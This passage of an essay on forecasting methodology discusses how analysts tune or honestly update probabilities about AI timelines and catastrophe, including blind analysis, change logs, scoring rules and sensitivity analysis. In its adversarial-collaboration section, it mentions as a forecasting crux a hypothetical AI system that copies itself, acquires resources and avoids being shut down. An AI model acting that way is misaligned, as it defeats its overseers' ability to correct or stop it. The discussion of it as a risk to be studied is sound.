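| | From 15 minutes (10 doublings) | From 15 nanoseconds (46 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
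| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 207 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, making the AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays its arrival by only 16 months. When a Reddit user ran the full model with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

The dates did respond to some data. In the same trial, the median moved to 2035 because other runs of the model used different curves. The result also depended on how quickly horizons were doubling, which the forecasters had estimated partly from METR's measurements. But the 10% was a guess, and the original model didn't allow for uncertainty about it.

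titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six different curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates for a superhuman coder from mid-2026 to never. One of the forecasters' arguments for acceleration, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, turned out to point the other way. If the delay used to be longer, the older models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, and progress since then has been slower than it looks.

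Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, withdrew that argument and paid a $500 reward for the mistakes found. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and defended including factors that nobody had measured. Leaving out such a factor also means guessing that it has no effect. A third commentator, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

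Lifland also said that he had tried not to choose inputs to fit his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning about how many inputs were intuitive, because readers might then dismiss a model he considered informative. He admitted that this reluctance might be motivated reasoning. Another commentator defended the model as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends, but passing that check means little if somebody can find a curve to suit almost any scenario.

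The forecasters' later actions are better evidence about their good faith than anything they said in the argument. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
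| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July move partly to corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a rebuilt version that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, mostly because of modelling changes and less because of new evidence. But in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount.

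People protecting a date would be unlikely to publish a shift of several years in one direction and then about a year and a half in the other. But the shift of three to five years came largely from modelling choices, which supports titotal's main complaint that those choices had determined the original dates far more than the data had. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't justify the old curve, because the forecasters may have been closer to the right date than many of their critics and still have had a poor argument for it.

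By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had written that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and had acknowledged a possible subconscious bias towards its existing views. Its forecasters had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. They disclosed one exception, which was that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before he set some of his inputs. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is a weak reason for confidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and already had a date in mind.

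### Humility in one direction

Forecasters often adjust a model's answer because the model might be wrong. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. Unknown mistakes can make a model's date too late as well as too early. Lifland chose a later date because he had made the same adjustment to the earlier model and thought it had improved the forecast. But by April 2026, his forecast had moved earlier by about as much as this adjustment had made it later.

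Kokotajlo has objected to one-sided humility in the other direction. In a review of Carlsmith's report, he imagined somebody in 1960 arguing that, because experts had been wrong about battleships and aircraft carriers, nobody should be more than 90% sure computers would have military uses. Whether computers would have military uses was an easy question, unlike the one the experts had got wrong. People who are worried about a catastrophe make the equivalent mistake when they say that nobody can rule one out and then treat it as likely.

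Humility should pull an estimate towards whatever the analyst would have said without the argument. Suppose an analyst would say 20% without a particular model, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound. If the model says 90%, the estimate should be:

(0.7 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.69

If the model's estimate is 1%, the same calculation gives 6.7%. Doubt about the model lowers the first figure by about a quarter and makes the second almost seven times as high. An analyst whose doubts only ever lower estimates, or only ever raise them, is probably using humility to reach the answer they want.

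### Pressure to sound respectable

Some forecasters have described skewing their own estimates. One noticed, after two conversations with people likely to be put off by high figures, that they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI within ten years. The same forecaster felt uneasy about answering 65% to survey questions where they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%, but gave that answer anyway.

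Another researcher suggested why the pressure might generally be to lower estimates. People sound like sober scientists when they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like prophets of doom when they call it likely. Some may also fear causing a panic or being accused of it.

If this pressure were strong, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. The evidence for that is mixed. In an anonymous 2021 survey of 44 people who worked on long-term questions about AI, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. That was higher than most public estimates at the time. But three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures. One of them, with 75 respondents, had a median of 10% on a question that also covered misuse. The answer options in that survey may have encouraged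 low estimates, since fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%.

Carlsmith has warned about shading estimates up as well as down, because some people exaggerate a risk to be on the safe side. Caution should affect the decision rather than the estimate. Suppose an analyst believes a risk is 5% but reports 15% to be safe. A planner who doesn't know this and doubles the figure for the same reason will prepare for a 30% risk, which neither of them believes.

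An accurate statement can also give the wrong impression. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%. That was enough to support the work he was recommending, but readers never learned his best guess, and many probably remembered 10% as his estimate.

MacAskill's words about stagnation could mislead readers in the opposite way. He wrote about what follows "even if" stagnation has a one-in-three chance. That phrase normally introduces a concession, so readers might suppose he thought stagnation was considerably more likely. But his best guess was 35%, less than two percentage points higher. To make a real concession, he would have needed to use something like 10%, the bottom of his own loose range, or Lifland's 5%.

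None of this is evidence of bad faith. MacAskill published the 35% himself, where anyone could compare it, and he may have meant only that stagnation matters even though it probably won't happen. But a reader who assumed that one in three was a deliberately low figure would have thought the case for worrying about stagnation was stronger than it was.

### Who gains from which number

AI companies benefit when investors expect powerful systems soon and when governments think those systems are safe. Their staff may exaggerate without meaning to. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their coding, but argues that a steady exaggeration would not distort the trend. The speed-up employees reported rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If everyone had reported double the true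 gain in both surveys, the true gain would also have grown twelvefold. This is a good argument if the bias was steady, but the first figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was an average from a later survey, so the two may not be comparable.

Campaigners raise money and attract attention more easily when a danger seems large and close, which encourages high estimates, but they also lose credibility if they seem hysterical. Sceptics have incentives too. An academic who has publicly dismissed a danger will find it embarrassing to take it seriously later, and low estimates are convenient for anyone who would rather work on something else.

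An incentive alone doesn't show that an estimate is wrong, or by how much. Incentives may have more influence on which estimates people examine. titotal was content to ignore AI 2027 until it spread widely, and only then read the model's code. A model that predicted superhuman coders in 2060 might contain just as many arbitrary choices, but few people would spend weeks of their spare time looking for them.

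## An order of work that makes tuning visible

titotal could find the arbitrary choices in AI 2027's timeline model because the forecasters had published it. Many long-range estimates are a single figure, and readers can't see how the analyst reached it or what the first attempt was. No procedure can prove good faith, since a dishonest analyst could invent the records. But an honest one can work in an order that leaves less room for tuning and makes the rest easier to see.

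| Step | Why it comes at this point | A sign that the analyst skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the definitions, end date and methods | Nobody knows yet which choices would favour which answer | "Catastrophe" means something different in the final draft, or the analyst won't say how many methods they tried |
| 2. Set the probabilities before working out what they imply | It is hard to aim at a conclusion one hasn't seen | The figure is just high enough to justify the plan |
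| 3. Check coherence | The analyst can still repair mistakes without knowing whom the repair helps | The analyst gives a number for one future and none for the others |
| 4. Log every later change, with its date, reason and direction | From here on, the analyst knows what each change would do | The analyst can't say what the figure was six months ago |
| 5. Argue the opposite case | There is now a definite number to argue against | Every objection the analyst discusses would move the figure the same way |
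| 6. Publish the first numbers beside the last | Readers can see how far the figures moved, and why | Only the final figures appear |

### Settling the method

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks from AI. Jackson and colleagues recommend thinking hard about a model's structure at the start, because it is difficult to change later. Part of that structure is which inputs the model treats as rising and falling together. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs to consider, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat all inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

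An analyst who makes that choice after seeing the total can change the answer a lot and still sound technical, as the different results from the "Dissolving AI Risk" survey show.

The workshop also favoured using several models with different assumptions. If the analyst lists the models in advance and reports every result, readers can tell whether three models agreed or the analyst tried three and kept one.

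If experts supply the numbers, the method has to cover how to ask them. In a typical structured elicitation, each expert answers the same written questions alone, discusses the answers with the others, then answers again alone. The organiser should choose the rule for pooling the answers before seeing any of them. Jackson and colleagues warn that the process is slow, expensive and open to bias, so it usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also say that experts struggle to give informed judgements without any data.

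Good evidence supports at least the pooling. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament whose answers were known. Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, though all 38 questions were short-range.

### Keeping the conclusion out of sight

In the 1930s, the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make it roughly 340 degrees and didn't measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the analysis. Until then he couldn't tell whether his answer agreed with earlier ones, so he had no reason to look harder for mistakes in one direction, which is what Feynman said physicists did after Millikan.

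This is called blind analysis. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended it to other sciences. In a modern version, a computer adds a secret number to the results or swaps the labels on the groups. The researchers decide how to clean the data and which corrections to make, and only then see the real results. MacCoun and Perlmutter's case relies mostly on experience in particle physics and cosmology, and much less on experiments that compare blinded teams with unblinded ones.

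Planners can copy the method by dividing the work. One person sets the probabilities while another uses made-up inputs to work out how different probabilities would affect the plan. Suppose a foundation should build emergency food stores if the chance of a global catastrophe is above 5%. An analyst who knows this threshold and believes the chance is about 4% may persuade herself that 6% is just as reasonable. If she doesn't know the threshold, she has no reason to prefer 6%.

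Blinding works less well here than in physics, because everyone knows that a higher probability of catastrophe strengthens the case for preventing one. Blinding can hide how much an estimate would have to change to alter the conclusion, but not whether it would have to rise or fall. People who work alone can't hide even the size of the change from themselves, but they can send their estimates to a colleague before they open the spreadsheet.

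### Repairs and the log

An analyst can tune the figures even during the coherence check. Suppose an analyst gives catastrophe 11%, a growth take-off 44%, stagnation 22% and continued growth 33%. The total is 110%, so 10 points have to be removed. Taking all 10 from catastrophe would leave it at 1%, and taking them from stagnation would leave catastrophe at 11%, yet both results are coherent. A fair default is to divide every figure by 1.1, which gives 10%, 40%, 20% and 30%. An analyst with a reason to do something else should write that reason down before seeing what the new figures imply.

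After that, every change goes into a log. This invented one follows the probability of catastrophe.

| Date | Probability | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 10% | | First estimate, after the coherence check |
| 16 February | 12% | Up | One of the sums had left out engineered pandemics |
| 1 March | 12% | None | Rechecked the spreadsheet and found no mistakes |
| 8 March | 12% | None | Saw for the first time what the figures mean for the budget |
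| 9 March | 8% | Down | "12% seems too high" |

The last change is plainly ad hoc, and the analyst made it a day after seeing the budget. The 1 March entry matters too, because an analyst who logs only the checks that find something can hide a habit of rechecking only unwelcome answers.

A log is more reliable than memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. When students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A year later, the analyst in the example could sincerely believe that the estimate had always been about 8%.

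### Why today's number must equal the expected later one

A log can also show whether the changes make sense together, because today's credence must equal the weighted average of the possible later ones, as in the earlier example of the expert survey. Suppose an analyst is at 10% now and sees a 40% chance of news that would raise the figure to 19%. If x is the figure without that news, then:

(0.4 × 0.19) + (0.6 × x) = 0.10

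So x is 4%. An analyst who would stay at 10% without the news expects to hold a credence of 13.6% later, on average. That analyst would sell a ticket on catastrophe for 10 today while expecting it to be worth an average of 13.6 later. The analyst should either raise today's estimate to 13.6%, plan a smaller rise if the news comes, or plan a fall if it doesn't.

Carlsmith applies this rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that many people became much more worried about AI when GPT-4 came out. That makes sense for people who were surprised by the progress, but those who had expected it should already have included it in their estimates. Carlsmith made this mistake himself and blames it partly on gut feeling, which responds more strongly to a system people can use than to one they only expect.

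The rule also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 1% thought they had a 60% chance of later being at 2%, their expected future credence would be 1.2% even if it fell to zero in every other case. A planner who dismisses a danger as 0.1% likely therefore has to be at least 90% sure that no evidence will ever bring them to 1%. Many people who give very low numbers have probably never asked whether they are that sure.

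An analyst can still reasonably think an estimate is more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose an analyst at 10% sees an 80% chance that the next generation of AI will be impressive, which would raise the estimate to 12%, and a 20% chance that it will disappoint, which would lower it to 2%. The average is still 10%, because the less likely change is larger. Carlsmith thinks some sensible views of AI risk work this way. Someone who thinks AGI is likely, and gives it a small chance of causing a disaster, should expect to worry more as it approaches and less once it has arrived safely. Conversely, someone who thinks a disaster will happen either by 2050 or never should become slightly less worried each year that nothing happens.

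A run of changes in one direction is therefore suspicious only if the analyst had no reason to expect it. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance that ten changes in a row are rises is 1 in 1,024. If each change has an 80% chance of being a rise, the chance is about 1 in 9.

Repeated swings are harder to excuse. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone at 20% should see at most a two-in-three chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. Ten such round trips in a row should have a probability below 0.5%, so an analyst whose log shows them is probably recording moods or headlines.

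None of these rules is a reason to defend an old number. If someone said 0.1% last year and now has good reasons to say 10%, Carlsmith thinks they should just say "oops".

### Arguing the opposite case

Trying to be fair may not be enough to prevent bias. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better, and most people came away more convinced of what they already believed. Asking readers to be as objective as a judge made no real difference. But the bias disappeared in a group who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been reversed.

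That question is almost the same as the second condition for good faith, so the experiment is encouraging. But the participants were students judging finished studies, and forecasts of the next seventy years may be harder to correct. A forecaster can still use the method by arguing in both directions. An analyst whose estimate is 10% could write the best cases for 30% and for 3%, then check whether either contains something the estimate left out. Arguing only for the lower number would be another form of one-sided humility.

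The opposite case is better still when it comes from someone who believes it. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and each side has to describe the other's views fairly. Rosenberg and colleagues organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with the 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants whose views on existential catastrophe appeared in the section on definitions. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

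The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's position. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas.

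| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The groups moved slightly closer together, but perhaps not because they persuaded each other. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, so they might have changed their minds even without the debate. Readers can see this because Rosenberg and colleagues published the first and last estimates along with people's reasons for changing them. Readers given only the final median of 20% would not have known that it had fallen, and adding the first median without the reasons would have made the debate seem more persuasive than it was.

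Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, each group could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. The project also gave the sceptics extra help in understanding the case for worry. Their views hardly changed, even though they read a series of essays by Karnofsky and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

### What the two groups still disagreed about

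The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median worried participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. But because the sceptics thought it so unlikely, knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Several popular topics were even less useful. For example, whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group.

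The groups agreed on much of what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would be far better than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

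Some of the disagreement came from more general beliefs. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continents. The two groups had in effect chosen different reference classes, and nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to show which is right.

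Other attempts have had similar results. Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had done research with their opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. An analyst who argues the opposite case should therefore not expect to come to agree with it, and two people who still disagree afterwards may both be acting in good faith. The exercise is mainly useful for finding which beliefs the disagreement depends on.

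### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Forecasters have less reason to tune their numbers if they expect someone to score them, provided the scoring rule rewards what they really believe. The best-known rule is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster's true belief is q, the expected score is:

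q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first term is smallest when p equals q. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and rules with this property are called proper. A rule that scored the absolute difference between p and the outcome would not be proper. The table shows what a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% can expect under each rule.

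| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the second rule, a forecaster who thinks something has a 30% chance does best by reporting 0%.

Scoring forecasts of human extinction has the same problem. If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to calculate the scores, so forecasts can only be scored if it doesn't. The Brier score is then p², where p is the forecast probability, and the best score goes to a forecast of 0%. People could still score forecasts of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but scores for forecasts about 2100 would come too late to help today's planners. The scores would also barely distinguish between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004.

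### Early indicators

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest two substitutes, one of which is to score forecasts of early warning signs. The signs should be closely related to the long-run danger but not to one another, since a planner learns little more from several signs that always appear together than from one.

Indicators are most useful if the analyst states in advance how each would change the long-run estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives existential catastrophe from AI a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 20%, as they should. If 2030 passes without such behaviour and Alice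 still says 20%, readers can ask what else changed.

Doing well on early indicators doesn't seem to show that someone is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had no clear link to their views on existential risk. The questions may not have been a very demanding test, either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters could gain little by foreseeing a break with the past.

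### Reciprocal scoring

The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. An organiser divides people with good records into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median answer. The organiser can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. If everyone expects the other team to study the question carefully and report what it finds, the best strategy is to do the same.

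Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, the second for predictions closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third through a lottery unrelated to accuracy.

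| What the prizes rewarded | Median error (standardised, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing, winners drawn at random | −0.34 |

The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person thought possible, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence about long-range questions, where nobody knows whether the superforecasters' own answers are close to the truth.

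The method can also go wrong if people coordinate on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers propose including at least one person who everyone knows will do the research, so that the others can win only by matching the careful answer. Friends on opposite teams might also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

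Private knowledge is a harder problem, because a forecaster who has found an important fact should ignore it if the other team won't know it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding one, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works for facts, but much of the disagreement about AI is over arguments that both sides already know and judge differently. A forecaster who believes a risk is 30% and expects the other team to say 5% will earn more by saying 5%.

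Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards forecasters for moving towards an accepted figure, the same tendency that misled physicists after Millikan. The theory behind it assumes that forecasters' errors are independent and average out to zero. If they all share a mistake, the method will reward them for repeating it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would ask each forecaster for both their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's. A forecaster whose own estimate is 30%, but who predicts that the other team will say 5%, can then win the prize with the prediction without hiding their own estimate.

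## Testing whether a conclusion is robust

An honest estimate can still be a poor basis for a plan if a slightly different estimate would lead to a different plan. A conclusion is robust if it stays the same across all the estimates a reasonable person could hold, and fragile if a small change reverses it. Tuning an estimate matters less when the conclusion is robust, because nobody gains by nudging 33% up to 35% if the plan stays the same.

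### A choice between two programmes

A hypothetical foundation can afford only one of two programmes: scientific research to keep growth going, or food stores and shelters to prepare for global catastrophes. The table gives an invented payoff, in arbitrary units, for each programme in each of MacAskill's four futures. Transformative AI stands in for his faster-growth trajectory.

| Future | MacAskill's credence | Science | Preparedness | Science's lead |
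|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 35% | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Transformative AI | 30% | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Continued growth | 25% | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Global catastrophe | 10% | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Research is worth most if growth would otherwise fade, and little if AI systems would soon have done it anyway. A programme's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of that future:

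science = (0.35 × 10) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.25 × 3) + (0.10 × 0) = 4.55

preparedness = (0.35 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.10 × 20) = 4.10

Science does best on these figures. The payoffs are invented, so we can't infer from this what MacAskill would fund. In his notes to What We Owe The Future, he favours actions that look good on many worldviews, such as building bunkers.

### The break-even probability

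To check the result, the foundation's analyst lowers the probability of stagnation to one in three, the round figure that MacAskill used in the book's main text, and raises the other three probabilities in proportion so that the total stays at 1. Science still ranks higher, by 4.41 to 4.15, and the analyst reports that the conclusion is robust.

At 30%, though, science loses by 4.13 to 4.26. The break-even probability, at which the preferred choice changes, must lie between 30% and one third. To find it exactly, let s be the probability of stagnation and keep the other three futures in the ratio 30 to 25 to 10. If stagnation doesn't happen, science is worth 1.62 on average and preparedness is worth 5.23. Then:

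science = 10s + 1.62 × (1 − s)

preparedness = 2s + 5.23 × (1 − s)

Science and preparedness are equally good when 8s = 3.62 × (1 − s), which gives s = 3.62 ÷ 11.62, or about 31%. Both formulas are straight lines, so they cross only once. Science is better above 31% and preparedness is better below it.

The analyst's test stopped about two percentage points above the break-even probability, which made a fragile result look robust. One in three is a natural number to try, and the analyst may not have known that the conclusion would change just below it. But someone who wanted the result to favor science could have chosen the same number deliberately. It is safer to calculate the break-even probability first, then ask whether any reasonable person's estimate falls on the other side of it.

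When the better option changes near the analyst's best guess, choosing the wrong one may do little harm, because the two options are worth almost the same there. At 30%, choosing science by mistake would lose only 0.13, or about 3% of the value of preparedness. The mistake is serious only if reasonable estimates also lie far past the break-even point.

### Taking the range from outside the analysis

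In this case they do. Lifland's 5% for stagnation is far below 31%. Someone who agreed with MacAskill about everything except AI could now reasonably give 12%, which is also far below. MacAskill's own loose range for each future, 10% to 50%, extends to both sides of 31%, so the analyst could have found the problem without consulting a critic.

The next set of probabilities is modelled on Lifland's views, but only the first two figures come from his estimates. The other two are invented to complete the list.

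| | MacAskill's figures | Set modelled on Lifland's views |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 35% | 5% |
| Transformative AI | 30% | 80% |
| Continued growth | 25% | 10% |
| Global catastrophe | 10% | 5% |
| Value of science | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| Value of preparedness | 4.10 | 3.7 |

Science loses by 2.1 on the second set, having won by only 0.45 on the first. A foundation that is unsure which set to believe can give each a weight. Science is the better choice only if the weight on MacAskill's figures, w, satisfies:

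0.45 × w > 2.1 × (1 − w)

That requires w to be above 82%. To fund science, the foundation would have to be very confident in MacAskill's figures, even though it started with them.

Analysts who invent their own ranges tend to stay close to the number they already have. Published estimates are a better source, but an analyst can still shape the range by choosing which estimates to include. Anyone who includes a forecaster who gives 1% should also include a well-informed person who gives 50%, if there is one.

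### Moving linked estimates together

Scaling up the probabilities of the other futures in proportion is a reasonable default when the analyst has no particular reason for lowering the probability of stagnation. If there is a reason, it usually determines which other futures become more likely, and this changes the break-even probability.

| Why stagnation seems less likely | Which future gains | Break-even probability of stagnation |
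|---|---|---|
| No particular reason | All three, in proportion | 31.1% |
| AI is improving faster than expected | Transformative AI | 30.5% |
| Countries are training more researchers | Continued growth | 28.6% |
| A great-power war looks more likely | Global catastrophe | 33.4% |

The last figure is slightly above one third. If the analyst had lowered stagnation to one third because of a greater danger of war, science would have lost by 4.38 to 4.40. The original test's result depended partly on the analyst's decision to spread the lost probability evenly.

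Forgetting to redistribute the probability at all is worse. If an analyst cuts stagnation to 30% and leaves the other three figures alone, the total is 95%. Science then scores 4.05 and preparedness 4.00, when science should score lower. The missing five points would have gone to futures in which preparedness does better on average.

Testing one estimate at a time can also hide a problem. Starting from MacAskill's figures, science survives each of these changes:

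- stagnation falls from 35% to one third;
- catastrophe rises from 10% to 11%;
- the payoff of preparedness in a catastrophe rises from 20 to 22.

With all three changes, science loses, 4.40 to 4.50. None of them is large, and someone slightly more worried about catastrophe than MacAskill might well make all three.

### Varying the payoffs

Analysts often vary the probabilities and leave the payoffs fixed, although the payoffs may be even harder to estimate. For example, nobody knows how many people a food store would save in a disaster that hasn't happened. In the next table, the other three futures stay in MacAskill's proportions, and only the payoff of preparedness in a catastrophe changes.

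| Payoff of preparedness in a catastrophe | Science wins if stagnation is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 39% |

With MacAskill's probabilities, the decision changes if this payoff reaches 24.5 or if science is worth 8.7 under stagnation instead of 10. Both differences are less than 25%, and few people could estimate either payoff that precisely.

Some payoffs might have the wrong sign. The table of payoffs assumes that more research does a little good if transformative AI arrives. If research instead helped dangerous technology arrive sooner, the payoff could be negative, and anything below −0.5 would make science the worse choice.

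The analyst doesn't need to know every payoff exactly, however, because only the difference between the two programmes in each future affects the choice. If both would save an extra million lives under continued growth, the choice stays the same. It makes sense to spend the most effort on the differences that are both large and uncertain, which here means preparedness's 20-point lead in a catastrophe.

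The foundation could report that, with these payoffs and the other futures in MacAskill's proportions, science is better if the probability of stagnation is above about 31%. It could add that the threshold rises to 39% if preparedness is 50% more valuable in a catastrophe than assumed. A reader who thinks stagnation is 15% likely can then see that the recommendation doesn't hold for them.

### Sensitivity analysis

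Economists faced a similar problem with statistical models. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that researchers fitted many models, perhaps thousands, to the same data and published the one they liked best. He wanted them to publish a sensitivity analysis, which describes how the conclusion changes as the assumptions change, an idea he summarized as "The mapping is the message". He thought a conclusion was not believable if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it.

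His main example was whether the death penalty deters murder. He used data from 44 US states in 1950 on murder rates, punishments, incomes, unemployment and other conditions. A model with all the variables implied that each extra execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 7.

Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to be in the model and which were doubtful. For each researcher, he calculated the highest and lowest estimates they could get by treating the doubtful variables differently. One who was sure only that punishments mattered would always find some deterrence, from about 1 murder prevented per execution to 23. One who was sure only that economic conditions mattered could find anything from 26 murders prevented to 12 caused. Three of the five ranges included zero. The figure of 13 therefore depended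 on opinions that the data couldn't settle. In such a case, Leamer advised suspending judgement or finding good reasons to narrow the assumptions.

His method, known as extreme bounds analysis, gives a wide range of results for the foundation. If each future must have a probability between 10% and 50%, science does best, winning by 2.1, with 50% for stagnation, 30% for continued growth and 10% each for catastrophe and transformative AI. It does worst, losing by 9.7, with 50% for catastrophe, 30% for transformative AI and 10% each for stagnation and continued growth.

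But hardly anyone who has studied the question gives a 50% chance to billions of deaths. If an analyst includes enough extreme combinations, almost every conclusion will look fragile. A reply to Leamer, *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, argues that extreme bounds are as arbitrary as the selective reporting they were meant to replace, and no more informative than traditional methods.

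The complaint about arbitrariness is fair, because whoever chooses the limits can largely determine the conclusion. This is less of a problem when the analyst publishes the limits, since readers can then object to them. One advantage of the break-even probability is that an analyst can calculate it without first deciding which estimates of stagnation are reasonable.

### Trying every reasonable combination

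Another approach is to try every reasonable combination of choices and look at all the results. Steegen and colleagues (2016) call this set of results a multiverse in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They tested the idea on a published claim that single women are less religious when they are most fertile, while women in relationships are more religious.

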